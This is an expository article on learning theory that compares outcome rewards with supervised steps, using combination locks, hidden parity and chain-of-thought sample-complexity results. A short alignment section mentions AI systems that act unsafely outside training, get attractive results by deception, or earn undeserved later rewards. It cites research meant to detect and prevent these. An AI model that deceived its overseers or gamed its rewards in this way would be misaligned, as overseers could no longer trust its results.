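# When can a behaviour be learned from outcome rewards alone, and when must its steps be supervised?

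## Outcome rewards, supervised steps and the cost of learning

Many machine learning tasks, such as proving a theorem, writing a computer program or playing chess, take a long run of steps. An *outcome reward* (or outcome supervision) judges only the finished result, either as right or wrong or with one score for the whole attempt. *Process supervision* is any feedback or teaching about the steps in between. Outcome rewards are cheap wherever a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that they do not identify which step caused the success or failure. Process supervision supplies that information, which usually comes from people paid to produce it.

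The *credit assignment problem* is the difficulty of working out which step deserves the credit or blame for an outcome. It is an old problem that also arises outside computing. *The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) starts with a semiconductor wafer that fails its final test after a hundred fabrication steps, any of which may have caused the defect. How much the missing information matters varies enormously between tasks. Some behaviours are nearly as easy to learn from outcomes as from steps, but learning others from outcomes alone would take more attempts or computing than anyone could supply.

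### A lock with twenty dials

A lock with 20 dials, each with two positions, has 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible settings. Suppose only one setting opens it, and the only test is to set all the dials and pull the handle. Each failed pull then rules out one setting, and a setting with 19 dials right fails in the same way as one with none right. Someone who never repeats a setting will need about half a million pulls on average.

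Now suppose that the lock and the setting that opens it stay the same, but each dial clicks when it is in the right position. There can then be at most one wrong guess per dial, so at most 20 in total and ten on average.

With 40 dials, the worst case with clicks doubles to 40 wrong guesses, while the worst case without them rises to 2^40 pulls, about 1.1 trillion. With clicks, the worst case is *polynomial* in the number of dials n, which means that it stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Without clicks, it is *exponential*, which means that every extra dial multiplies it by a constant, here two. Faster machines help little with exponential growth, since a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more dials in the same time.

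Theorists therefore tend to treat a problem as feasible if the number of attempts it requires grows polynomially with its size, and as hopeless if the number grows exponentially. This rule of thumb describes growth, so it can mislead at any particular size. For 20 dials, a polynomial such as n^10 is about ten trillion, far more than the exponential 2^20, which is about a million. A ten-dial lock without clicks has only 1,024 settings, and someone could try them all in an afternoon.

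### Policies, episodes and horizons

*Reinforcement learning* is learning by trial, from rewards. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) describes the standard set-up. At each step, the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward (often zero) and moves to a new state. A complete run is an *episode*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, H. The *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing the policy so that episodes yield more reward.

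A language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, fits this description. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem statement and the steps so far as the situation, and the next step as the action. The text of these steps is the model's *chain of thought*. Other researchers count every token as an action, so the same solution may have a horizon of ten in one paper and several hundred in another.

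Researchers have long studied this lock under the name "combination lock"; *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. The variant closest to the silent dials appears in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022). In it, the learner sees the same blank observation at every step before the last, and only the final reward is informative, so the problem amounts to choosing among exponentially many unrelated options. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a far larger lock, with ten actions at each of 100 steps, on which random play earns the best reward with probability 10^-100.

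Foster and Rakhlin's own version differs in that the learner can see where it is. It moves along a chain of states, where a good action leads to the next state and a bad action leads to a dead end. The only reward is at the far end of the chain. Choosing at random takes on the order of 2^H episodes, but a learner that records which actions led onward and repeats them wastes at most one episode per state. So a reward that comes only at the end does not by itself make a task exponentially hard. The silent dials are hard because neither reward nor observation separates a good start from a bad one.

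Even there, the reward carries a faint signal. Setting the first dial correctly doubles the chance that random settings of the others will open the lock, from about one in a million to one in 500,000. But detecting that difference would take around a million tries, and by then the lock would probably already be open.

Most current models learn by *gradient descent*. A model's behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. The training program calculates how a small change in each number would alter the error, shifts them all slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the same procedure makes the actions from well-rewarded episodes more likely. If every episode scores zero, there is no slope to follow and the model can't improve. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* describes the same problem for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running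 estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. If the estimates start at zero on a combination lock, they all stay at zero until the first complete success.

### What it can mean to supervise a step

Process supervision comes in three forms, which researchers do not always distinguish. Uesato and colleagues, for instance, use "process-based" both for training on human-written solutions and for training on human judgements of the model's own steps.

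A *worked solution* is a training example that shows the correct intermediate steps as well as the answer. For the lock, it would be a card listing the 20 positions. Theory papers call this chain-of-thought supervision. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) compares it to studying mathematics under a master and seeing the working, including false starts, while other pupils see only the polished proofs. In the paper's formal model, the learner has to predict only the last token, whether or not it saw the steps in training.

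A *step label* (or process reward) is a score for a step that the learner itself has taken. Uesato and colleagues collected step labels by showing annotators a model's solutions and asking them to mark the first major mistake in each. They counted every step before the mistake as correct, and the mistake and every later step as incorrect, which gave them 9,856 labels from 1,560 solutions. A model trained to predict step labels is a *process reward model*, and it can score steps that no person has read.

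*Approval of steps* is an overseer's judgement that a step is a good idea, made without looking at what the step leads to. The main example is MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method proposed by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025). The overseer estimates how useful each action will be for the rest of the task, and training optimises the action only for its immediate reward and that estimate. In the lock example, a locksmith, who may be wrong, approves a dial's setting before anyone has pulled the handle.

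On two-way dials the card and the click look almost equally good, because a wrong guess reveals the right position at once. With 1,000 positions per dial, the card still gives the answer at a glance, but the clicks may take 999 wrong guesses on each dial, or 19,980 in all. Language models choose among many thousands of tokens at every step, so a proof that worked solutions make a task quick to learn does not show that step labels would. Worked solutions are not always better, however. They show the path of someone who made no mistakes (or whose mistakes are not the learner's), so they give no guidance to a learner that has strayed from that path, whereas step labels assess whatever the learner actually did.

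Moving from step labels to approval also changes whether the feedback is guaranteed to be correct and how training uses it. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) compares process with outcome supervision using step rewards that are correct by definition, whereas an overseer's forecast may be wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning with step labels maximises the total reward over the episode, so a model can gain from an early action that sets up high scores later, including scores it does not deserve. MONA removes that incentive by optimising each step separately, so the same scores can produce different behaviour under the two procedures.

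Papers that study step labels differ in how they model the outcome. In Jia and colleagues' model, the outcome is the sum of the step rewards, so a good step adds to it whatever happens in the other steps. Emadi analyses tasks in which the outcome is a product, so the result is right only if every step is right. The lock and most proofs are tasks of this kind. A process with 100 steps and 99% accuracy on each gets 99 steps right on average, but it gets all 100 right only about 37% of the time.

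"Outcome" can also refer to different kinds of feedback. In *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025) give the learner the correct final answer to each training question. A model trained by reinforcement learning is more often told only whether its own answer was right. The two are equally informative for a yes-or-no question, but when a question has a million possible answers, learning that one is wrong rules out only that one.

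### Examples, computation and exploration

A behaviour can be hard to learn for any of three reasons.

One measure of how hard a behaviour is to learn is *sample complexity*, the number of examples or episodes a learner needs to reach a given accuracy, regardless of how much computation it uses. Hanneke and colleagues use the usual definition, which is the smallest number of random labelled examples that guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, an error of at most ε on a new example, for any true rule in the given class and any distribution of inputs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses essentially the same measure for learning by trial.

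Learning takes computation as well as examples. The clues of a Sudoku fix its solution completely, but the solver still has to work it out. Similarly, a task is *computationally hard* to learn when the examples suffice in principle but no fast algorithm of a given kind can use them. A hardness result may rule out every fast algorithm or only those that learn by gradients. The standard illustration is hidden parity, the task of telling whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) describes this task as notoriously resistant to gradient-based training without supervised steps. Joshi and colleagues report examples and computation separately because a task can require little of one and a prohibitive amount of the other.

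*Exploration* is the trial and error needed to find any success at all. A learner needs it when it has to generate its own data, but not when it is given examples with their answers. Exploration is what makes the silent lock hard to learn, since checking a setting takes almost no computation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* describes an idealised case that removes this need by letting the learner try any action from any situation. For the lock, that would mean starting with the first 19 dials already set.

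For language models, the number of attempts needed depends on the *base model*, the pretrained model from which reinforcement learning starts. A base model does better than random guessing. If it gets each dial right nine times in ten, it opens the 20-dial lock on about one attempt in eight, which gives plenty of successes to reward. With the same accuracy per dial, it would open a 200-dial lock about once in 1.4 billion attempts.

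*Coverage* is how much probability the data or the starting model gives to the situations and actions that a good policy needs. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) measures it, roughly, by the number of responses one must draw from the base model before a high reward turns up by chance. The paper also counts the rewards that an algorithm requests separately from the samples that it draws from the model. A verdict from a human judge or a slow proof checker may take far more time or money than another sample, and an algorithm can need few verdicts but an enormous number of samples.

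A claim that supervised steps give an exponential reduction is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which quantity is reduced. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) needs two different measures. When the learner can ask to see intermediate steps, the paper counts the steps it asks for. When the learner has only a check on the final result, the main quantity is how good the base model must be initially.

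### Why the question matters for alignment

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, but training can produce systems that don't. *Learning Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, gives the example of a model that does well on its training objective but acts unsafely in a different setting.

People often favour process supervision for reasons other than the cost of learning. Uesato and colleagues suggest that steps a person can follow may help to reveal a system that gets attractive results by deception. But annotation is expensive, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model trained on approval will miss excellent strategies that no overseer understands. A developer can weigh these reasons and choose, as long as both kinds of feedback lead to the wanted behaviour.

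The developer loses that choice if outcome rewards cannot teach the behaviour within any training budget the developer can afford. The developer must then supervise steps in some form, find a better starting model or an easier route to the first success, or do without the behaviour. Emadi writes that intermediate feedback may be "a cost-saving measure or a feasibility requirement". Which of the two it is for safe behaviour depends on whether the behaviour resembles the silent dials and on how much of it the base model can already do, so the arithmetic of locks cannot settle the question alone.

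## Hidden parity: a task learned with its steps and not without them

The silent lock is hard because the learner must explore, but hidden parity requires no exploration, since every example comes with its correct answer. Gradient descent still fails to learn the task once the inputs reach a few dozen bits, but it learns quickly if the examples also show the steps. Wies and colleagues proved a version of this contrast in 2022. Earlier theorists had shown that networks fail without intermediate supervision, but according to the 2022 paper, nobody had proved that networks succeed with it.

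### The task and its 15 labels

Each input is a string of d bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The correct answer is whether a particular half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. These positions are the same for every string, but the learner does not know which they are. It has to predict the answers for new strings.

Suppose there are eight bits and the secret positions are 1, 4, 5 and 8. The string 10110101 has ones at positions 1, 4 and 8 and a zero at position 5, so the count is three and the answer is "odd". A worked solution counts the ones in pairs of positions. Positions 1 and 4 hold two ones (even), positions 5 and 8 hold one (odd), and an even number plus an odd number is odd.

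With 32 bits, the secret subset has 16 positions, and there are 601,080,390 ways to choose it. Wies and colleagues pair the 16 secret bits in order and label each pair odd or even, which gives eight labels. They pair those labels to get four more, pair those to get two, and pair the last two to get the answer. The resulting 15 labels form a binary tree. Each label depends on only two earlier entries, whereas computing the answer directly from the input requires combining all 16 secret bits.

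Only someone who already knows the subset could write the first 14 labels. In the worked solutions, the teacher breaks that rule into steps small enough to learn.

### Why the final answer gives gradient descent almost no signal

Suppose the learner's guess shares 15 of its 16 positions with the true subset. Over random strings, it is right exactly half the time. Write "even" as +1 and "odd" as −1, and multiply the guess's answer by the true answer, so that the product is +1 when the guess is right. The positions in both subsets cancel out, leaving the parity of the two positions where the subsets differ, which is +1 as often as −1. The parities of any two different subsets are uncorrelated in the same way. As with the lock, a nearly correct guess is therefore right no more often than one that shares no positions with the true subset.

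Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out how this affects the gradient. With squared error, the gradient for any one weight, averaged over all strings, is the difference between two terms. The first is the model's output multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that weight, and it does not depend on the secret subset. The second is the true answer multiplied by the same sensitivity. Only this second term can reveal anything about the subset, and it measures how well the sensitivity, as a function of the input, correlates with the target parity.

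No function can correlate well with many parities at once. The parities are uncorrelated with each other, so the squares of a function's correlations with them add up to no more than the function's own average square. If there are M candidate subsets, the average squared correlation is at most 1/M of that bound. The theorem applies this to the gradient, whose variance across possible targets is at most G²/M, where G² bounds the average squared sensitivity of the model to its weights.

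For 32 bits, M is about 601 million, so the part of the gradient that depends on the subset is typically no more than about 1/24,500 of G. For 64 bits, M is about 1.8 × 10^18 and the fraction falls below one in a billion. The bound holds for any architecture and any setting of the weights, so making the network deeper or wider doesn't avoid it.

In practice, a training program estimates the gradient from a batch of n examples, with a random error of very roughly G/√n. The signal therefore stands out from the error only when n is close to M, which for 32 bits means hundreds of millions of examples for a single reliable step. The blog post *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* compares this to hunting for treasure with a box that says "warmer" or "colder", but gives the correct answer with probability 2^-100 and a random one otherwise. The box isn't worth a dollar even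 if the treasure is worth a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any parity, on randomly chosen subsets of the input bits. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than chance within a reasonable time. The analysis points to gradients that contain almost no information about the target as the cause. People often blame this kind of failure instead on local minima, where training settles into a mediocre solution that no small change improves.

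Parity was known to be hard to learn before deep learning. A *statistical-query* algorithm uses no individual examples, only averages of chosen quantities over the data, each given with a small error. The average gradient is one such quantity. Each query can correlate noticeably with only a few of the candidate parities, and the error hides the differences among the rest, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries.

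Parity is the extreme case of a wider class of hard learning problems. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) define cross-predictability, which is roughly how well one randomly drawn target function predicts another. For parities, it shrinks exponentially with the size of the input. They prove that certain deep learning algorithms fail under a much weaker condition, when cross-predictability shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial in the input size.

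### What the two-bit steps change

For the first intermediate label, the same calculation allows a much larger signal, up to about 1/22 of G, because the label is the parity of just two bits and 32 bits contain only 496 pairs. Later labels can also depend on earlier ones, but even the last label has only 46 entries before it (32 bits and 14 labels), which form 1,035 pairs.

An upper bound that allows a gradient signal does not prove that one exists. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measured the signal in a related task with pictures. Each input was a set of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. One network scored each image and a second combined the scores. When trained only on the final answer, the system learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When each image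 was also labelled, it reached a good solution within 2,500 steps. The measured signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient was consistent with these results, falling almost to zero at three images without the separate labels.

Training failed here even though the chain had only three steps, because the system also had to learn to read the images, and its only information about how to read them came through the final parity.

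Wies and colleagues added a guarantee of success, which a better signal alone does not provide. They analysed a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running internal state. During training, the network receives the true earlier labels whenever it predicts the next one, a practice known as *teacher forcing*. In use, it has to build on its own predictions instead, so one early mistake could spoil every later prediction.

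A short lemma in the paper shows that when the network uses its own earlier predictions, its error rate on the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the separate steps, measured with the true earlier labels supplied. If the network would get all 15 labels for a string right when given the true earlier labels, it also gets them right from its own predictions, because those predictions are the true labels. It can therefore fail only on strings where at least one step goes wrong even with the true earlier labels, and the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities (the *union bound*). If each of the 15 steps has an error rate of 0.1%, the final error rate is at most 1.5%, however the errors are correlated.

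Given the lemma, it is enough to show that the network learns each step. Wies and colleagues prove that it does when trained by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly drawn example. For any chosen error ε and failure probability δ, the average error over training falls below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The network size and the numbers of examples and updates are all polynomial in d.

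The polynomial is enormous, though. In the appendix, a task's complexity includes the sequence length raised to the power 16 + 3N + p, where N is the number of earlier entries that each label depends on and p is the degree of a polynomial that computes the label. For parity, N and p are both 2, so the power is 24, and the required number of updates grows with the square of the complexity. For a sequence of 46 entries, this is about 10^80 updates before any other factors, while a computer could try all 601 million subsets in minutes. Experiments are needed to show whether training is practical at 32 bits.

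### The experiment from 8 to 256 bits

Wies and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, on the same task. The models had 12 layers and were the size of BERT-base, a language model from 2018. The table gives the average number of training steps before accuracy on held-out strings passed 60%. Models that passed 60% usually became almost perfect soon afterwards.

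| Input bits | Steps needed with intermediate labels | Steps needed with the final answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 12 | – | 4,049 |
| 14 | – | 31,160 |
| 16 | 333 | 211,660 |
| 18 | – | 1,534,000 |
| 32 | 1,480 | no learning |
| 64 | 11,000 | no learning |
| 128 | 58,330 | no learning |
| 256 | 720,160 | no learning |

With the labels, doubling the number of bits multiplies the training steps by between 4 and 12, which is consistent with polynomial growth. Without them, adding two bits multiplies the training steps by about seven at the top of the range.

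The researchers report no learning at 32 bits after more than 2 million steps, although their table records only that it took more than 100,000. The longer run is less decisive than it sounds. If every two extra bits keep multiplying the required steps by seven, 32 bits would take more than a trillion, so a failure after 2 million is expected. The steady rise in required steps from 8 to 18 bits, where the models did eventually learn, is better evidence for exponential growth.

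### Linear algebra solves the same task

The final answers contain everything needed to find the secret subset. For each position, let an unknown be 1 if the position is in the subset and 0 if it is not. Each example then gives one linear equation, because its answer shows whether the unknowns at the positions where the string has a one add up to an odd or an even number. Any 32 independent equations determine the 32 unknowns. Equations from random strings are not always independent, but with 42 strings the chance that more than one subset fits the answers is below one in a thousand.

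Solving the equations takes Gaussian elimination, which students learn in a first course on linear algebra. According to Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, the method needs a number of examples proportional to d and a number of operations proportional to d³, or about 33,000 operations for 32 bits. *the subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* says an undergraduate could do it in a few hours. The method needs noiseless labels, because one wrong label can corrupt the whole solution.

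So parity is hard to learn because of the algorithm. The task has low sample complexity, but it is computationally hard for learners that use examples only through averages. A developer facing a task like this could either supervise the steps or change the algorithm.

Even for gradient methods, the impossibility proof covers only full gradient descent, where each update uses the average over all inputs. It also assumes that each gradient is blurred by a small error, which shrinks exponentially with d. Kim and Suzuki point out that the version stated by Wies and colleagues is valid only for certain adversarial choices of that error. Real rounding errors are not chosen adversarially.

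Wies and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't rule out learning parity with stochastic gradient descent. The gradient from a single example is not an average, so it can carry that example's individual bits into the weights. If the initial weights are set in the right (and very unnatural) way, the updates can carry out an efficient parity-learning algorithm. The blog post goes too far when it extends its conclusion to every architecture and to any learning algorithm "including SGD", because its argument requires noisy updates that use only information averaged over examples. Ordinary training from random initial weights fits that description fairly well, and the experiments agree, but this is an observation about normal practice that the theorem doesn't cover.

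Statistical-query bounds also cannot show that a particular parity is hard. They show that every algorithm fails on some subset of the input bits, or on most subsets if they are drawn at random, but for any given subset an algorithm might have that answer built in. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this gap for networks with one hidden layer. In practice, the parity of all the input bits is no easier for gradient methods to learn than the parity of a smaller subset, even though there is only one such function and so no secret subset to find. The paper argues that any explanation must depend on the particular model and training algorithm. This matters outside parity too, because a developer usually wants one specific behaviour, not one drawn at random from a huge class.

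### Tasks that no fast algorithm learns from answers alone

Wies and colleagues also have a result that extends beyond problems linear algebra can solve. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time can also be computed by a polynomial-size circuit of simple logic gates, each with a few inputs. If the worked solution lists every gate's output in order, each label depends on a few earlier entries, as in the parity tree, and the same theorem applies. With enough intermediate labels, a network can therefore learn any such function with polynomially many examples and updates.

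There are some of these functions that a polynomial-time learner cannot learn from inputs and final answers alone, whether or not it uses gradients. This half of the result rests on a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. Cryptographers have designed functions that are quick to compute with a secret key and whose outputs are assumed to look random to anyone without it. A learner that predicted the outputs better than chance could tell them from random ones, so no such learner exists if the assumption holds. Wies and colleagues show that a different assumption, from computational complexity and also unproven, would suffice.

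This separation is stronger than the one for parity but less natural. It uses functions designed to be unlearnable, and the labels that make them learnable expose the inner workings of the cipher on every example. Every gate also needs a label, and a circuit can have a great many gates. For parity, the number of labels grows in proportion to d, and the paper leaves open whether a fixed number would be enough. Later work on chained parities, covered further on, studies learners that see only part of a solution. According to the paper, it also remains unclear which practical tasks need decomposition and which a network can learn end to end.

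### Parity with transformers

The original proof was for an old type of recurrent network. Since 2024, several groups have proved similar results for simplified transformers, and these proofs show more clearly what the steps contribute.

A transformer uses *attention*, a set of weights over positions, to select earlier entries. Kim and Suzuki analyse a one-layer model in which the rest of the network is fixed to compute the parity of two attended values, so only the attention weights are learned. With all values written as +1 or −1, the product of the label and the two entries at the correct positions is 1 on every example, while for almost any other pair it averages close to zero. The gradient is therefore largest at the correct positions. With teacher forcing and somewhat more than d² examples, a single large update is enough to learn all of them.

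They also prove a hardness result for training on a finite set of examples, which is closer to practice than an average over all inputs. With exponentially many examples, gradient methods that aren't given the steps need exponentially many updates. With only polynomially many examples, the proven minimum number of updates is polynomial, so there is still a gap, but the theorem does not show that it is exponential. The result is weaker here because different parities are no longer perfectly uncorrelated on a small sample, which weakens the argument that their signals cancel.

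The experiments in the same paper used 64-bit strings, 100,000 examples and secret subsets of up to 32 bits. A model trained on the final answer alone stayed at chance, while one trained with teacher forcing solved the task. A third model received the same intermediate labels but had to generate its own chain during training. It failed on the final answer and eventually became unstable, because errors in early steps made the feedback on later ones useless. A filter fixed the problem by switching off later steps until the earlier ones produced informative values. Correct labels for every step were not enough without a way to stop errors from building up.

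Lyu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently*, extend the analysis to step labels. Their model writes its own chain and receives a reward for each step that is correct given what it has just written, even if that was wrong. With these step rewards, every step gets useful feedback from the start, and the model learns the whole chain in one update. The labels that Uesato and colleagues collected are stricter, because they count everything after the first mistake as incorrect. When training instead compares the model's own chain with a fixed correct solution, the model learns one level of the tree per update, so a subset of 16 bits takes four updates. With a reward for the final answer only, the gradient again contains little information about the subset.

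For parity, step labels work about as well as worked solutions, as they did on the two-way dials. The same caution applies to steps with many possible values. The model also has a lot of help, because its attention is restricted in advance to the level of the tree just below.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, give a different argument for the same contrast. Their worked solutions take the secret bits one at a time and keep a running parity. Given the current parity, exactly one input bit correlates with the next value, so the model can pick it out. Without the steps, no single bit correlates with the answer. They prove that a one-layer transformer shown the steps learns from a number of examples roughly proportional to the input length, while without the steps the number is exponential in the size of the secret subset.

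Wen and colleagues' hardness proof covers stochastic gradient descent, but only when training makes a constant number of passes through the data and the model is too small to store enough information about the examples. For 32-bit strings and a subset of 16 bits, that memory threshold is on the order of 500 bits. The models that Wies and colleagues trained had tens of millions of weights, so a shortage of memory cannot explain why they failed. In Wen and colleagues' experiments on 30-bit strings, the number of examples needed grew exponentially with the size of the subset when training left out the steps, and linearly when it included them.

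### How much of the input a step needs

Parity is an artificial task, and it would be useful to know in advance which other tasks behave like it. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called the *globality degree*. It is the smallest number of input tokens needed, in addition to knowing how often each token occurs, to gain appreciable information about the answer. For a parity of k bits (with k at most half the input), the globality degree is k, because any k − 1 of the bits leave both answers equally likely. With running parities as intermediate labels, it drops to two.

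Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer, trained from scratch, can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They have proved the "only if" part for one variant of a graph task. In the basic version, the input lists the connections of a graph that is either one large loop or two loops of half the size, and the model has to say whether two points are in the same loop. Any small part of the graph looks the same in both cases. A transformer with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps when the smaller loops had seven points or more. Transformers learned the task easily when the training examples traced the path from one point to the next.

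The paper also separates two things that a chain of thought provides: room for intermediate results and supervision of what goes into it. Under the same technical assumptions as the first proof, a transformer that can write any number of intermediate tokens but gets feedback only on the answer still fails on the graph task, because it has no signal about how to use the extra computation. This result applies to models trained from scratch. Feedback on the answer can be enough when the training data already contains a few worked solutions. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) took models that had seen occasional worked solutions for the parity of 50 bits and brought them from chance to 100% accuracy with a reward for the final answer alone.

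Even with full supervision of the steps, a model may fail on problems longer than those it was trained on. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer only on six-step worked solutions of the graph task. It solved new examples of that length perfectly but failed when the path had 12 steps, although each step was the same simple operation. They got the model to handle longer paths by changing the format so that it could use only the question and the latest step to write the next one. With a similar format for parity, models trained on up to 30 bits solved problems with 50 to 55 bits.

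## Worked solutions versus final answers: how many examples the steps save

For parity, the final answers contain enough information to find the secret subset, and the steps save computation. On other tasks, the steps might also save examples. Since 2025, theorists have worked out how many examples they save in one model of step-by-step generation, assuming a learner with unlimited computing time. The saving can grow in proportion to the number of steps, but not exponentially.

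### One rule, applied T times

In the model of Joshi and colleagues, an unknown rule reads a prompt, which is a string of tokens, and adds a token to the end. It repeats this on the lengthened string until it has added T tokens, the last of which is the answer. Tokens are usually 0 or 1, so the answer is a yes or a no. For each training prompt, a learner given worked solutions sees all T tokens, while one given final answers sees only the last. Both are tested only on the last token.

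The same rule applies at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. In an earlier model by Eran Malach, by contrast, each step could have its own rule. The number of examples then has to grow in proportion to T, even with worked solutions, because there are T rules to learn.

Suppose first that the learner has a finite list of candidate rules. A rule that gives the wrong answer on more than 1% of prompts matches any one training answer with probability below 0.99, so it matches all m answers with probability below 0.99^m. If there are 2^100 candidates, about 7,400 examples are enough to eliminate all the bad rules with 99% confidence. For 2^200 candidates, about 14,300 are enough. For a finite class, the number of examples needed with final answers alone grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates and does not depend on the chain length T.

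Many classes are infinite, for instance because their rules contain real-valued weights. Theorists measure the size of such a class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes and no answers is matched by some rule in the class. Rules of the form "yes if the number is above a threshold" have VC dimension 1, because a threshold can give any single number either answer but cannot give a yes to the smaller of two numbers and a no to the larger. For a class with VC dimension d, ordinary learning takes (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant factor, where ε is the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure.

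### How the number of examples grows with the chain

Let d be the VC dimension of the rule for a single step, and T the number of steps. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to reach a fixed accuracy grows at most like d log T with worked solutions and at most like dT with final answers alone.

The proof counts the strings on which the rule's behaviour could matter. In m worked solutions, the rule produces mT tokens, and the learner can read the text before each one, so there are mT such strings. Without the steps, each prompt could have continued in up to 2^T ways, so the count rises to m2^T. On N strings, a class of VC dimension d can behave in only about N^d different ways. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about d log(mT) with the steps and d(log m + T) without them.

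Some classes do need a number of examples proportional to T. In an example from Hanneke and colleagues, the rule contains a secret, infinitely long string of bits. Given any beginning of that string, it produces the next bit, and given anything else it produces 0. The one-step class has VC dimension 1. If the secret string starts with T zeros and the prompts are 0, 00, 000 and so on up to T zeros, then the answer after T steps to the prompt with k zeros is bit k + T of the secret string. These T answers are unrelated, so the VC dimension after T steps is T.

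A worked solution for the prompt with k zeros shows bits k + 1 to k + T, which include the answers to all the shorter prompts, so the learner can fail only on a prompt longer than any it has seen. After m random examples, the next prompt is longer than all of them with probability at most 1/(m + 1), and even then a guess is right half the time. About 50 worked solutions therefore reduce the expected error to 1%, whether T is a thousand or a million. With only final answers, the learner has to see about 98% of the prompts and guess the rest to reach the same error. If all prompts are equally likely, that takes about 3,900 examples when T is a thousand and 3.9 million when T is a million.

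This rule is closer to a lookup table than to a method of reasoning. Hanneke and colleagues proved that other classes can have almost any growth rate between constant and linear, provided that the rate never decreases and that doubling T at most doubles it (more generally, that the rate for a sum of two lengths is no more than the sum of their rates). They get intermediate rates by restricting which bits of the secret string are free. If the free bits are numbers 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, a stretch of 100 bits contains at most ten of them, and the requirement grows like the square root of T. They also proved that no single number of the same kind as the VC dimension can identify the classes with slower than linear growth and bound their rates. The length of a task's solutions is therefore not enough to predict how many examples the steps would save.

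### Removing the last dependence on T

With worked solutions, it remained unclear whether the factor of log T was necessary. Hanneke and colleagues removed it in April 2026, but their bound contained another factor that can be exponential in d. Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, then proved the best possible bound. For yes-or-no tokens, it is (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant, the same as for learning a single step.

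The result holds even if the learner has to get every token of the chain right, which might seem to require a thousandfold lower error rate at each step of a 1,000-token chain. The learner is acquiring a single rule that it applies at every step, so each worked solution tests that rule in 1,000 places and eliminates any candidate that gets one of them wrong.

Li's algorithm is impractically slow because, for every new prompt, it builds a graph of all the chains the class could produce. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) reaches the same bound for yes-or-no tokens with a standard technique. The method trains several predictors, each on a random resample of the worked solutions, and has them vote on every token. For 99% confidence, 18 predictors are enough for chains of 1,000 tokens and 28 for chains of a million. A single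 predictor that fits all the training solutions can still need the extra factor of log T in training examples, because it may make a mistake at any of the T steps. The vote is correct as long as most predictors are right at each step, even if different ones make mistakes at different steps.

### Linear thresholds: a saving from d² to d

A more natural class is the *linear threshold*, which multiplies each of the last d bits by a weight and outputs 1 if the sum is large enough. It is roughly a single artificial neuron that reads its own output. There are only about 2^(d²) different such rules on strings of d bits, so the argument for finite classes shows that about d² final answers are enough, however long the chain. Joshi and colleagues did not know whether that many were necessary.

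Learning from final answers alone can require d² examples, up to a constant factor, once the chain length T reaches d². *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) shows this by storing about d numbers in the weights, each with about d binary digits. The prompt selects a number and a digit, and the chain reads out the number's digits starting from the most significant. The digits can be anything, so knowing the answers to some of these roughly d² prompts doesn't help predict the others. With worked solutions, about d examples are enough.

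However, the proven lower bound on the VC dimension is d²/3024², which is larger than d only when d exceeds nine million. The theorem shows how the gap grows but gives little idea of its size for a threshold of ordinary width.

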